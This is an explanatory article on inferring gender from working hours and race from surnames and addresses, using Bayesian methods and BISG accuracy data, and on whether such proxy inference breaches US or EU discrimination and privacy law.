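# Inferring gender or race from correlated data: disparate treatment, privacy violation, or neither

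## What is being asked when gender is inferred from working hours?

Discrimination law in the United States and Europe forbids employers, lenders and others to base certain decisions on characteristics such as race or sex, which are called protected attributes. A company that builds a statistical model to make such decisions usually leaves these attributes out of the model's data. But surnames and addresses correlate with race, and weekly working hours correlate with gender, so anyone who knows these correlations can use such data to guess a particular person's race or gender. It is unsettled whether making that guess, or acting on it, violates discrimination law or privacy law.

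Suppose a lender wants a model that predicts which applicants will repay a loan. The lender's compliance team can see every field in the applicants' files, including gender. The developers who build the model work from a copy that omits gender but includes hours worked per week, because hours affect income and income affects repayment.

*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2023) says that institutions often separate developers from compliance staff in this way. Its main example is finance, where a lender may not ask about an applicant's race but must still prove that its decisions do not discriminate. Withholding protected attributes from a model does not end complaints of discrimination. The paper cites the Apple Card, a credit card accused of giving women lower limits than equally qualified men, although its model was trained without explicit use of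 gender.

Most of their paper concerns how developers can work out people's recorded attributes from the compliance team's answers to fairness checks. Working hours come up only in the closing paragraph. They write that someone who already knows that hours correlate strongly with gender might be able to "infer gender with reasonable accuracy" from that one feature. They call it "debatable" whether such indirect inferring would legally violate disparate treatment (roughly, the ban on treating someone worse because of a protected attribute) or privacy. They contrast this with the fairness checks, which draw on the recorded attributes themselves, and call the guess "inferring" and the disclosure "leaking". They also leave open whether it would be legal for a developer to combine both methods to get better predictions than either would give alone.

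This is only a remark about future work. Hamman and colleagues did not measure how well hours predict gender, and they offer no legal analysis of the point they call debatable. They also describe the inference itself as the possible violation. But a lender does several things with an applicant's file, and the legal answer can differ among them.

### Holding, inferring, deciding, obtaining

A scenario by a writer named Croll, quoted in *Data Mining and the Discourse on Discrimination*, runs through most of the steps in a few lines. A company collects information on the music you listen to. You assume it wants to recommend songs. It uses the music to guess your race instead, and then it uses the guess to deny you a loan. Carried over to the lender, with one more step that Croll's company had no need of, the acts are these:

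1. Holding a correlated feature. The lender has a column of weekly hours. Nobody has yet drawn any conclusion about gender from it.
2. Inferring the attribute. Someone, or some program, computes from the hours that a given applicant is probably a woman. The estimate may be wrong: a man who works twenty hours a week may come out as a probable woman.
3. Deciding on the basis of the inference. The lender refuses the applicant, or charges her more, because of what the hours suggest about her gender.
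4. Obtaining the recorded attribute. A developer gets hold of the gender entry in the compliance team's file, whether by opening the file or by reconstructing the entry from answers to fairness checks.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points out that a modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a collection of face photographs, but not every system built on those photographs uses that ability against anyone. The paper calls the extent to which someone could reconstruct a protected attribute from a feature "proxy capacity", and a decision's dependence on that feature "proxy use". It argues that a claimant should have to show both.

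Inference can also happen without any decision about the person. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, describes how Jernigan and Mistree predicted the sexual orientation of Facebook users in 2009 from the share of their friends who identified as gay men. They did this for research and made no decisions about the users. He also describes how the US retailer Target reportedly built a "pregnancy prediction" score from purchases of around 25 products and used it to time its advertising. Target acted on an intimate inference but refused nobody anything. As he notes, another organisation could use the same score to turn pregnant women away.

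The hard case is a model that computes a repayment score directly from working hours, without estimating gender at any step. If applicants with short hours score lower because short hours stand in for being a woman, the result is very like a decision based on inferred gender. Weerts and colleagues similarly write that a model can infer an excluded characteristic "implicitly". A large part of the dispute is whether the law should treat implicit inference like explicit inference.

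Keeping the acts apart is also useful in practice. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) treat "collected" and "inferred" as separate states of information, and say that moving from one state to another changes the questions about accuracy and legal basis. An applicant who gave her working hours so that the lender could check her income has not obviously agreed to have her gender estimated.

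### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which governs discrimination at work in the United States, lists five protected attributes. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2* makes it unlawful for an employer to refuse to hire, to dismiss or otherwise to discriminate against anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin".

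The concept of disparate treatment comes from the statutory words "because of". A manager who turns down an applicant because she is a woman has committed it, even if there was a second reason, such as thin experience, since the statute requires only that sex was "a motivating factor". Business necessity is no defence to a claim of intentional discrimination.

Disparate impact concerns neutral rules, whatever the motive behind them. An employer might, for example, promote only staff who work at least fifty hours a week. The rule applies to men and women alike, but it may exclude far more women. If someone shows that it does, the employer must show that the rule is job related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can also lose by refusing to adopt an alternative practice that the complaining party has proposed.

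A proxy is a feature that correlates with a protected attribute and can stand in for it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a single feature, such as the name on a résumé, can reveal gender, as can a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose system has learned from twenty years of data that people in one postcode tend to default. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but if the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing everyone who lives there still harms people of that origin.

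Whether the bank has committed disparate treatment or disparate impact depends on how the terms are defined, and definitions differ. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) describes disparate treatment as the intentional and direct use of a protected class for a prohibited purpose, so a bank that never thought about race would not have committed it. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written from inside the lending industry, defines it as "the use of demographic information or proxies to issue decisions", which also covers postcodes and the lender's data on working hours. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports a similar split among scholars. Some regard proxy discrimination as a particularly worrying form of disparate impact, while others insist that an employer should not be allowed to do indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly. A writer's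 choice of definition can therefore settle the working-hours question without any argument. The narrower definition is closer to how most scholars have read US law. According to Weerts and colleagues, they have assumed that leaving out the protected attribute is enough to avoid disparate treatment, unless someone picked the remaining variables on purpose to disadvantage a group.

The choice matters more for lenders than it did a year ago. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal statute against discrimination in lending. In April 2026 it removed the "effects test" from those rules, and it says in its summary of the change, on its page for *12 CFR Part 1002*, that the statute does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The new official comment, quoted by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, still makes an exception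 for neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics". Another firm, Husch Blackwell, explains that this exception applies where there is discriminatory intent. So under this statute, as the agency now reads it, the lender with the hours column can be liable only for disparate treatment.

An employer with the same column could still face claims under both theories. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII disparate impact is unconstitutional as interpreted by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for workplace discrimination. But the opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026).

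The nearest European terms are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and a defendant can rarely justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification.

### Two bodies of law with different objects

Privacy law covers who may collect, derive or share information and for what purpose, while discrimination law covers why someone made a decision or which group it harmed. An interviewer who sees that an applicant is a woman does not invade her privacy, but rejecting her for being a woman breaks discrimination law. A developer who looks up every applicant's gender out of curiosity, and then does nothing with the information, invades the applicants' privacy but does not discriminate against them.

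*Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) distinguishes the two norms by what they measure. Nondiscrimination is about adverse actions. Privacy is sometimes about actions too, but often it is about how much an observer has learned about a sensitive fact. An observer may learn the fact and never act on it. An action may also depend on the fact, but an onlooker who is unaware of that dependence learns nothing about the fact from seeing the action.

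Data protection law also starts to apply earlier than non-discrimination law. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), written while the EU's present data protection regulation was still a proposal, observes that data protection law applies as soon as anyone collects or otherwise processes personal data, whereas non-discrimination law becomes relevant only once there is a difference in treatment. On this account, inferring gender is not enough to make non-discrimination law relevant, because a lender could estimate every applicant's gender, ignore the estimates and treat nobody worse.

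Even when a decision follows, the standard test can miss an inference from hours. Datta and colleagues write the decision as O = s(X, A), where O is the outcome, s the system, X the entry that records the sensitive attribute and A everything else the system may use. In their model, the core of disparate treatment is whether the outcome changes when X changes and A is held fixed, for example whether a refusal becomes an approval when the entry is switched from female to male. The lender's model has no such entry. It computes O = s(A), so the switch changes nothing, and the test detects no disparate treatment however closely the hours in A track gender. Their test for disparate impact compares the rate of adverse outcomes among women with the rate among men, and the same model may fail that test badly.

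The result depends on two choices in the model. First, the model changes the entry in the data and leaves the person as she is. The paper gives a good reason for this, using race as its example: imagining someone with a different race means also imagining a different spouse, address and job, and then the comparison is no longer about the system. But working hours are part of a job, so this choice removes the route by which gender affects the lender's decision. Second, the paper deliberately leaves motive out of the model. A lender that kept the hours column to screen out women would pass the test and still face a claim of disparate treatment in court. The test is a good check on whether a system uses a recorded attribute, but it cannot be used to settle whether using a stand-in amounts to the same thing.

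Privacy law also provides grounds for allowing the inference. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes how the law in many countries lists some types of information as sensitive, typically ethnicity, religious belief and sexual orientation. Surnames and working hours are not the sort of information that is listed. The paper observes that rules built on this distinction would be "severely challenged" if ordinary data really were enough to discover sensitive information. The lender can also argue that it took nothing confidential, since the applicant supplied her hours herself and the correlation is common knowledge.

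Wachter (2019) argues in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising* that neither data protection law nor non-discrimination law accounts for the new groups that companies form from inferred or correlated characteristics. That is probably too sweeping for the lender's case. Under the purpose limitation principle in European data protection rules, a company should not reuse data for an unrelated purpose, and guessing gender from hours that an applicant gave as evidence of income may breach it. If the lender then uses the guess against women, it harms a group that discrimination law has protected for decades.

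However, someone has to notice first. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that when a bank's website automatically refuses a customer, she cannot see why, or whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women. A guess about her gender that never left the lender's computers would be even harder for her to discover.

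## How well do working hours reveal gender, and names and addresses race?

Working hours are weak evidence of gender among American workers as a whole. Guessing each worker's gender from usual weekly hours is right about 58% of the time, compared with 52% for always guessing "man". Hamman and colleagues were therefore too generous when they suggested that someone who knows how hours correlate with gender could infer it reasonably well from hours alone. Surnames and addresses are much stronger evidence of race. The standard way of combining them correctly identifies the race of about 85% of voters in Florida and North Carolina, although it misses a third of the Black voters there.

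### From hours to odds

A guess like this depends on two things: the share of women among workers in general, and how much more often the observed hours occur among women than among men. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how to combine them. Write W for "this worker is a woman", M for "this worker is a man" and h for the hours in the file, and read the vertical bar as "given". Then:

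P(W | h) = P(h | W) × P(W) ÷ P(h)

P(M | h) = P(h | M) × P(M) ÷ P(h)

Both lines contain P(h), the share of all workers who have those hours, so it drops out when we divide one line by the other:

P(W | h) ÷ P(M | h) = [P(h | W) ÷ P(h | M)] × [P(W) ÷ P(M)]

The posterior odds equal the Bayes factor times the prior odds. The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the group's share of the population. The Bayes factor is how many times more likely those working hours are among women than among men. A factor above 1 raises the odds that the person is a woman, a factor below 1 lowers them, and a factor of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

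This calculation uses counts from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. In 2024 there were 69.7 million women and 74.8 million men in wage and salary jobs, so the prior odds are 0.93 to 1, and a worker picked at random has a 48% probability of being a woman. Of the women, 15.5% usually worked under 30 hours a week, compared with 7.9% of the men. The Bayes factor is the ratio of those shares, which is 1.95 when calculated from the unrounded figures. Multiplying it by 0.93 gives odds of 1.82 to 1, so the probability that a worker with those hours is a woman is 1.82 ÷ 2.82, or 65%. The same steps give the table's other rows, for longer hours. The Bureau has no band that begins at 50 hours, so the last row begins at 49.

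| Usual weekly hours | Share of women | Share of men | Bayes factor | Chance that the worker is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 15.5% | 7.9% | 1.95 | 65% |
| Exactly 40 | 58.4% | 63.2% | 0.92 | 46% |
| 49 or more | 5.6% | 12.0% | 0.46 | 30% |

Hours are weak evidence of gender mainly because about 61% of all these workers have a 40-hour week, which moves the estimated chance that a worker is a woman by only two percentage points, from 48% to 46%. Shorter and longer hours are stronger evidence, but still far from conclusive. No band below 40 hours is more than 66% female, and men make up 35% of the people who usually work 20 to 24 hours. Even among people who work 60 hours or more, 28% are women.

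The best rule using hours alone is to guess "woman" below 40 hours and "man" otherwise, which is right 58% of the time. If the lender's applicants resembled the national workforce, the hours column would let it classify about six more applicants in a hundred correctly than guessing "man" for everyone. But its applicants may differ from the workforce, and hours would predict gender much better if most of the women worked part time and most of the men worked full time.

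Algorithmic fairness researchers often use Adult, a dataset of US census records, to train models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. *FairCompass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) walks through an imagined audit of one such model. The auditor finds that almost half the records show exactly 40 working hours a week, and that men outnumber women two to one. Always guessing "man" is therefore right about two thirds of the time, so guesses based on hours have to beat a much higher baseline than they would in the real workforce.

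### Why small groups are harder to pick out

A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence but leaves out the base rate, so the same evidence can support opposite guesses in different populations. At an engineering firm where one employee in ten is a woman, the prior odds that an employee is a woman are 1 to 9. If the Bayes factor of 1.95 for short hours holds there too, the odds for someone who works 25 hours a week rise to about 0.22 to 1, a probability of only 18%. In the national workforce, the same hours made "woman" the better guess.

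Sharma calculates how strong evidence must be to make someone 95% certain of a person's group. A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, the prior odds are even, so a Bayes factor of 19 is enough. If the group is 3% of the population, the prior odds are about 0.031 to 1, so the factor must be about 614, and a factor of 19 gives only a 37% chance of membership. If the group is 80% of the population, a factor of 4.75 is enough. Sharma uses this to set a separate threshold for each group when testing whether a feature is a proxy. A factor of about 2 from working hours is weak by any of these standards.

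Names show the same effect. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) gives the example of the surname Lee, which is relatively common among Asian voters in Florida. But the state has so few Asian voters that most voters named Lee are white or Black, and guessing that one of them is Asian would usually be wrong.

### Adding weak features together

A real application file has many columns, and weak clues add up. If the features are independent of one another within each sex, their Bayes factors can simply be multiplied. Take a worker with under 30 hours a week, a job in office and administrative support, and a bachelor's degree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 14.9% of employed women and 5.3% of employed men had such office jobs in 2024, a factor of about 2.8. Some 45.1% of the women and 38.1% of the men had at least a bachelor's degree, a factor of 1.18. Then:

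0.93 × 1.95 × 2.8 × 1.18 ≈ 6.0

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%. Working hours raised the estimate from 48% to 65%, occupation raised it to 84%, and the degree added only two more points.

Occupation provided most of the information about gender in this example, and it is a useful predictor across the workforce. The Bureau sorts workers into 22 broad occupational groups. Guessing the more common sex in each group would be right for 69% of workers, compared with 53% for always guessing "man". The guess is much more reliable in a few groups. Men hold 96% of the jobs in construction and extraction, and women hold 85% of those in healthcare support. A lender that deleted the hours column because it hinted at gender, but kept the occupation column, would have removed the weaker predictor.

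But the 86% depends on a false assumption of independence. If the file also had a column for monthly hours, which merely restated the weekly figure, multiplying by 1.95 again would raise the estimate from 65% to 78% without any new information. Hours and occupation overlap less than that. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that in 2025, 15% of people at work in management, business and financial jobs worked fewer than 35 hours, compared with 23% of everyone at work. Short hours are evidence of gender partly because some kinds of job have both shorter hours and more women. Multiplying by a factor for hours and then by one for occupation counts that part of the evidence twice, which is the usual reason multiplication makes people too certain.

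It can also make them too cautious, as the Bureau's figures on marriage show. These figures cross marital status with part-time work (less than 35 hours a week), so the multiplied estimate can be checked against the real share of women.

| Part-time workers | Chance of being a woman, by multiplication | Actual share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Married, living with spouse | 62% | 72% |
| Never married | 63% | 56% |

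Marital status alone reveals little about a worker's gender. Combined with short hours it reveals quite a lot, because only 6% of married men work part time, compared with 20% of men who have never married. The difference is smaller among women, with 19% of married women and 28% of never-married women working part time. Age has a similar effect. Women are 57% of part-time workers under 25 and 74% of those aged 35 to 44. Multiplying factors one column at a time misses these combinations, but a statistical model trained on complete records can find them without anyone specifying them.

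*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested how well classifiers could predict a protected attribute from all the other data in a record. It used datasets popular in fairness research and trained a classifier ten times on each. The classifiers were scored by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

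Predicting gender from the Adult data scored 0.93, while hours alone would score about 0.6 in the Bureau's national figures. Adult also has a column for a person's place in the household, with values including "husband" and "wife", which probably accounts for much of the 0.93. Predicting gender from a collection of chest X-rays scored even higher, at 0.998, though few people would think of an X-ray as a record of gender.

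The results for race were much less uniform. The classifier scored only 0.68 on Folktables, a dataset of US census survey records used here to predict employment, and 0.69 on COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants. So a long list of ordinary facts about a person doesn't always reveal race, and people who want to guess it usually use names and addresses.

### From a surname and an address to a race

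The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. Researchers use it to study health, voting and lending when their records contain no race, and regulators have used it to look for discrimination in lending. It applies the same rule as the working-hours example, with more than two groups. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, set out the formula, which comes down to five steps:

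1. Look up the surname in a table from the US Census Bureau. The latest edition, released in April 2026 from the 2020 Census, covers 156,620 surnames and gives the racial make-up of the people who have each one.
2. Divide each group's share of the surname by its share of the US population. The result shows how over- or under-represented the group is among people with that name.
3. Find the census area that contains the address, and look up its racial make-up. These shares serve as the base rates.
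4. For each group, multiply the result of step 2 by the local share.
5. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 100%.

This example uses a person who lives in a mostly white neighbourhood and has a surname that many white and many Black Americans share. The national shares are from the 2020 Census, but the surname and neighbourhood shares are invented.

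| Group | National share | Share of surname | Surname ÷ national | Share of area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.8% | 60% | 1.04 | 80% | 0.830 | 77% |
| Black | 12.1% | 33% | 2.73 | 8% | 0.218 | 20% |
| Hispanic | 18.7% | 3% | 0.16 | 7% | 0.011 | 1% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 1% | 0.17 | 3% | 0.005 | 0.5% |
| Other | 4.8% | 3% | 0.63 | 2% | 0.013 | 1% |

The surname is evidence that this person is Black, because Black people are almost three times as common among those who have it as in the country as a whole. But the neighbourhood outweighs the surname, so anyone who needs a single answer will choose "white". If the same person lived in an area that is 70% Black, 20% white, 6% Hispanic, 1% Asian and 3% other, the probability that they are Black would rise from 20% to 89%.

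According to *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022), locating each address in its census block gives the best results, but matching people to zip codes brings most of the gain in performance. A lender that keeps only the zip code therefore loses little performance.

BISG assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. Dasanaike and Imai point out that this fails for Asian Americans, because Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans all count as Asian but tend to have different surnames and live in different places. *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) tested how much better the method would do with perfect inputs, building the tables from state voter files and then applying BISG to the same voters. This ruled out outdated census figures as a source of error, but relative accuracy for small groups was still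 poor.

The surname table also leaves out names with fewer than 100 bearers, which excludes about 10% of the population. For these people, the usual software substitutes the national racial make-up for that of the surname. The surname then cancels out of the formula, so the prediction depends only on the address. Using voter files from Florida and North Carolina, Dasanaike and Imai found that 16% to 18% of Asian voters and 10% to 12% of Hispanic voters had unlisted surnames, compared with 6% to 11% of white voters. For Asian and Hispanic voters with unlisted surnames, BISG did barely better than a baseline with no information about the individual.

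### Whose race the method gets wrong

Several southern states ask people for their race when they register to vote, so researchers can check guesses against voters' own answers. Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, did this with the 2018 voter files of Florida and North Carolina. Their version of BISG used party registration as well as surname and census tract, and they took the most probable group as the guess. This guess was wrong for 15.1% of voters in Florida and 15.4% in North Carolina. Guessing that everyone was white would have been wrong for 35% and 29%, so the method improves on that baseline much more than working hours did for gender. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a rival method, similarly puts the overall accuracy usually reported for BISG in the low-to-mid 80s.

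The overall figure flatters the method, though, because most of these voters are white and white voters are the easy cases.

| Self-described race | Share of Florida voters | Wrong guesses, Florida | Wrong guesses, North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64.8% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| Black | 13.8% | 33.5% | 34.1% |
| Hispanic | 16.8% | 15.1% | 23.7% |
| Asian | 2.0% | 47.5% | 34.0% |

Most of BISG's errors label non-white voters as white. It mislabelled 24.7% of non-white voters this way in Florida and 31.6% in North Carolina. It rarely put people into a minority group by mistake. In Florida, it labelled only 2.9% of voters who were not Black as Black, and 0.8% of those who were not Asian as Asian. The "Asian" label is still unreliable, because about 98% of Florida's voters are not Asian, and an error rate of 0.8% among them produces roughly three wrong labels for every four right ones. The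 "Black" label is more reliable, and is correct for nearly four in five of the voters who receive it.

BISG's accuracy depends on income as much as on race. Argyle and Barber found that it misclassified about half of Black voters in census tracts with a median income of $50,000 to $60,000, and nearly all of them in the wealthiest tracts. As in the worked example, they explain that surnames such as Brown and Johnson are common among both Black and white people, so BISG relies on the neighbourhood, and wealthy neighbourhoods are mostly white. Hispanic and Asian surnames are more distinctive, and income affects accuracy less for those voters. A lender that used BISG to turn away Black applicants would miss many of the well-off ones and turn away some white applicants who live in Black neighbourhoods.

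They also tried to improve the method by feeding its probabilities into a second model, together with other facts about the voter and the neighbourhood. The share of Black voters the model missed fell from 33.5% to 23.1% in Florida and from 34.1% to 27.1% in North Carolina. But more people who were not Black were classified as Black, 4.1% instead of 2.9% in Florida. Overall accuracy improved by less than one percentage point in either state.

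Surnames are also less reliable evidence of race for women who take a husband's surname, since the name is then evidence of his race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) measured this with records of more than 38 million voters in six southern states, using an extended version of the method that adds first names. It correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women, and 85.8% of Hispanic men but only 79.0% of Hispanic women. The difference was about one point for white voters, and the method was slightly more accurate for Black women than for Black men.

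To find out whether marriage was the cause, Dasanaike used two decades of North Carolina files, which record the surname a woman had before she changed it. He looked at women who now shared a surname with a man of another race at the same address. Using their current surnames, the method correctly classified 10.9% of the Hispanic women and 13.5% of the Asian women. Using their earlier surnames, it correctly classified 50.6% and 40.1%. Among women whose partner was of the same race, the earlier surname did no better than the current one, so the errors are hard to attribute to something else about the women with partners of another race. But marriage explains only part of the gap in accuracy between Asian men and Asian women, which shrank from 9.6 points to 4.9 when Dasanaike left out every woman with the surname of a partner of another race.

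### Probabilities, labels and lists written by a language model

Some of the error comes from turning BISG's probabilities into a single label for each person, which discards information. If a hundred people each have a 70% chance of being white and a 30% chance of being Black, labelling each by the most likely group gives a hundred white people. Adding up the probabilities gives seventy white people and thirty Black people, which is about right. In Chasalow and colleagues' study of Florida's 2026 voter file, the labels overstated the white share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated both shares, but by only 1.4 points for white voters and 0.8 for Black voters.

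So the same method can describe a population well and still predict an individual applicant's race poorly. Its accuracy about groups helps compliance staff, who use BISG to look for gaps between groups and don't need to know any one applicant's race. A lender that wanted to treat applicants worse because of race would have to infer each applicant's race, and would be wrong as often as the method misclassifies individuals.

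Until recently, this kind of inference was possible only for groups that the Census Bureau tabulates by surname, which mostly confined it to the United States. Chasalow and colleagues' main result is a way around this limit. They asked a language model, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, for surnames typical of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans, 300 at a time, using separate prompts for different national origins. They kept the 1,000 that came up most often for each group.

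Such a list is not enough by itself, as the case of Lee shows, because it contains no base rates. The method therefore sorts all surnames, listed or not, into clusters by how closely they resemble the names on each list. In any area, the share of people whose names fall in a given cluster should equal the sum, over all groups, of the group's share of the local population times the proportion of that group with such names. The census gives the local population shares, so with data from enough areas, the method can solve for the proportions. The rest of the calculation is ordinary BISG.

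On a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, the method performed about as well as standard BISG without using the Census Bureau's table of surnames by race. In Florida, a few hundred surnames per group gave nearly all the benefit. Chasalow and colleagues also used versions of the method to tell Chinese from Japanese residents in the 1900 US census and to predict religious sect from the Lebanese voter registry. Where even the local shares are missing, the method can estimate them from the lists, but then names on one group's list should rarely occur in the others, and the list must not favour one region. A European lender that wanted to guess its applicants' ethnic origin could probably meet those conditions for some groups without any official table of surnames.

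## When does a model that is never given gender or race rely on them anyway?

A model that never receives an applicant's gender can still rely on it when another feature both reveals gender and affects the model's output. Training tends to produce such a model whenever gender helps predict the outcome and nothing else in the data explains the difference in outcomes between genders. Researchers mostly agree on this, but they disagree about how closely a feature must track gender or race to count as a proxy, and about whether it matters why the feature is useful.

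### Why deleting the column fails

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, give a short proof that leaving out the column guarantees nothing. Write z for gender and x for everything else in the file, and suppose that x determines gender exactly through some rule g, so that z = g(x). Then for any model f(x, z) that uses gender, there is another that does without it:

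f̃(x) = f(x, g(x))

A model that is never given gender or race can still rely on them when other data fully reveal them. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. Such a model can make the same decision about every applicant as a model that is given gender or race, so Lipton and colleagues argue that it should look no less legally suspect.

The remaining columns in a dataset are unlikely to encode gender or race exactly, but in some datasets they come close. In Adult, a dataset of census records, Weerts and colleagues found that all but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as wives are women. Deleting the gender column while keeping the household column therefore does very little to hide the gender of married people.

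A model that could reconstruct gender will not necessarily do so. A standard training algorithm looks for patterns that improve predictions, and reconstructing gender improves them only if gender carries information about the outcome. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020), add the condition that the permitted data must lack a more direct measure of whatever makes the attribute predictive. Weerts and colleagues use car insurance as an illustration. Women tend to drive more safely and make fewer claims. If the insurer has no good measure of careful driving, its model may use part-time work instead, because part-time workers are more often women. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of shopping at a men's clothing store, which can predict car claims in the same way.

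The insurer could also delete part-time work, but Prince and Schwarcz warn that removing the obvious proxies only leads the system to use less obvious ones. They argue that a direct measure of driving would help more, because gender would then add little to the prediction.

A model can rely on gender or race without anyone intending it to. The legal scholars Barocas and Selbst wrote in 2016 that even "extremely careful" data miners can end up with models that pick out proxies. This can happen whether or not gender predicts the outcome for a fair reason. If managers have unfairly given women lower ratings for years, a model that predicts those ratings will be more accurate if it can infer who is a woman.

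### Two lenders with the same model

Imagine two lenders whose data omit gender but include weekly hours. At both, women make up 65% of applicants who work under 30 hours and 30% of those who work 49 or more, as in the national figures. The repayment rates are invented.

| Usual weekly hours | Lender A: women who repay | Lender A: men who repay | Lender B: women who repay | Lender B: men who repay | Repayment rate both models predict |
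|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 91.75% | 91.75% | 90% | 95% | 91.75% |
| 49 or more | 93.5% | 93.5% | 90% | 95% | 93.5% |

At Lender A, people who work longer hours earn more and repay more often, whether they are men or women. At Lender B, hours have no effect on repayment and predict it only because they are correlated with gender. Men there repay more often than women for some reason that the file does not record. The average repayment rate for people who work short hours at Lender B is 0.65 × 90% + 0.35 × 95%, which is 91.75%.

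The two models are identical, so nobody could tell the lenders apart without knowing the applicants' genders. If the developers added gender and trained again, Lender A's model would keep using hours and ignore gender, while Lender B's would drop hours and use gender. In a real lender's data, hours would probably be predictive partly in their own right and partly as a proxy for gender.

At Lender B, a man who works short hours is as likely to repay as any other man, but the model puts his chance of repaying at 91.75% instead of 95% because short hours are more common among women.

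The distinction between proxy capacity and proxy use does not separate these lenders, because hours reveal gender equally well at both (capacity) and affect the prediction equally at both (use).

It is easy to check whether a model uses a suspected proxy when the proxy is a single feature, such as the hours in an applicant's file. A tester can change the hours and see whether the score changes. It is harder when several features reveal the attribute only in combination, which Weerts and colleagues call a complex proxy. They imagine a boys' school that began to admit girls in a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but anyone who attended and is old enough to have left before that year must be a man.

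Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, found a similar combination in a German credit dataset. The dataset contains no single woman who wants a loan for a car, so "single" and "car" together imply a man. Single women do buy cars, but a model trained on these records can still use the pattern. Sonna and Grastien looked for a minimal set of facts that guaranteed approval for an applicant they call Yahya. The set left out his gender but included his being single and wanting a car loan, so in this dataset it could apply only to men.

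Even specifying the combination is difficult with photographs. Weerts and colleagues explain that to test whether a model uses skin colour, an auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour.

### Competing definitions of a proxy

Michael Tschantz compared the main definitions in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and found gaps in all of them.

Many writers call a feature a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute. In 2015, Feldman and colleagues used this idea to build a test for disparate impact that measures how well someone could predict the attribute from the other features. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) note in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that limiting how strongly the inputs are associated with the attribute also limits how strongly any model's outcomes are associated with it. So if the attribute is hard to predict, that is good evidence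 that the dataset is safe, but if it is easy to predict, someone could use the dataset to discriminate, though a given model may not.

A test based on correlation alone also counts too many features as proxies. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin variant, which correlates with race. If a doctor uses it to predict sickle cell anaemia, it would be odd to call it a proxy for race. Correlations also vary with the population. He imagines a feature that has no correlation with the attribute in the world as a whole, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. Whether a hiring program that uses the feature contains a proxy would then depend on where its customers are.

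Causal definitions are narrower. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues proposed counting a feature as a proxy only if the attribute influences it, directly or indirectly. This excludes some obvious stand-ins. For example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs could ask every applicant to gather shopping carts. Willingness to do so predicts low costs because both result from good health, but neither causes the other.

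Datta and colleagues combine correlation with causation, and they look inside the model. Suppose a bank approves loans in mostly white postcodes and refuses them in mostly Black ones. To hide this, it also approves people who have shown little interest in borrowing, until race and approval no longer correlate. A comparison of approval rates would find nothing. Datta and colleagues break the model into its component calculations and look for one whose result is strongly associated with race and also affects the final decision. The bank's postcode check meets both conditions. They measure association with this formula:

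d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] ÷ H(X, Z)

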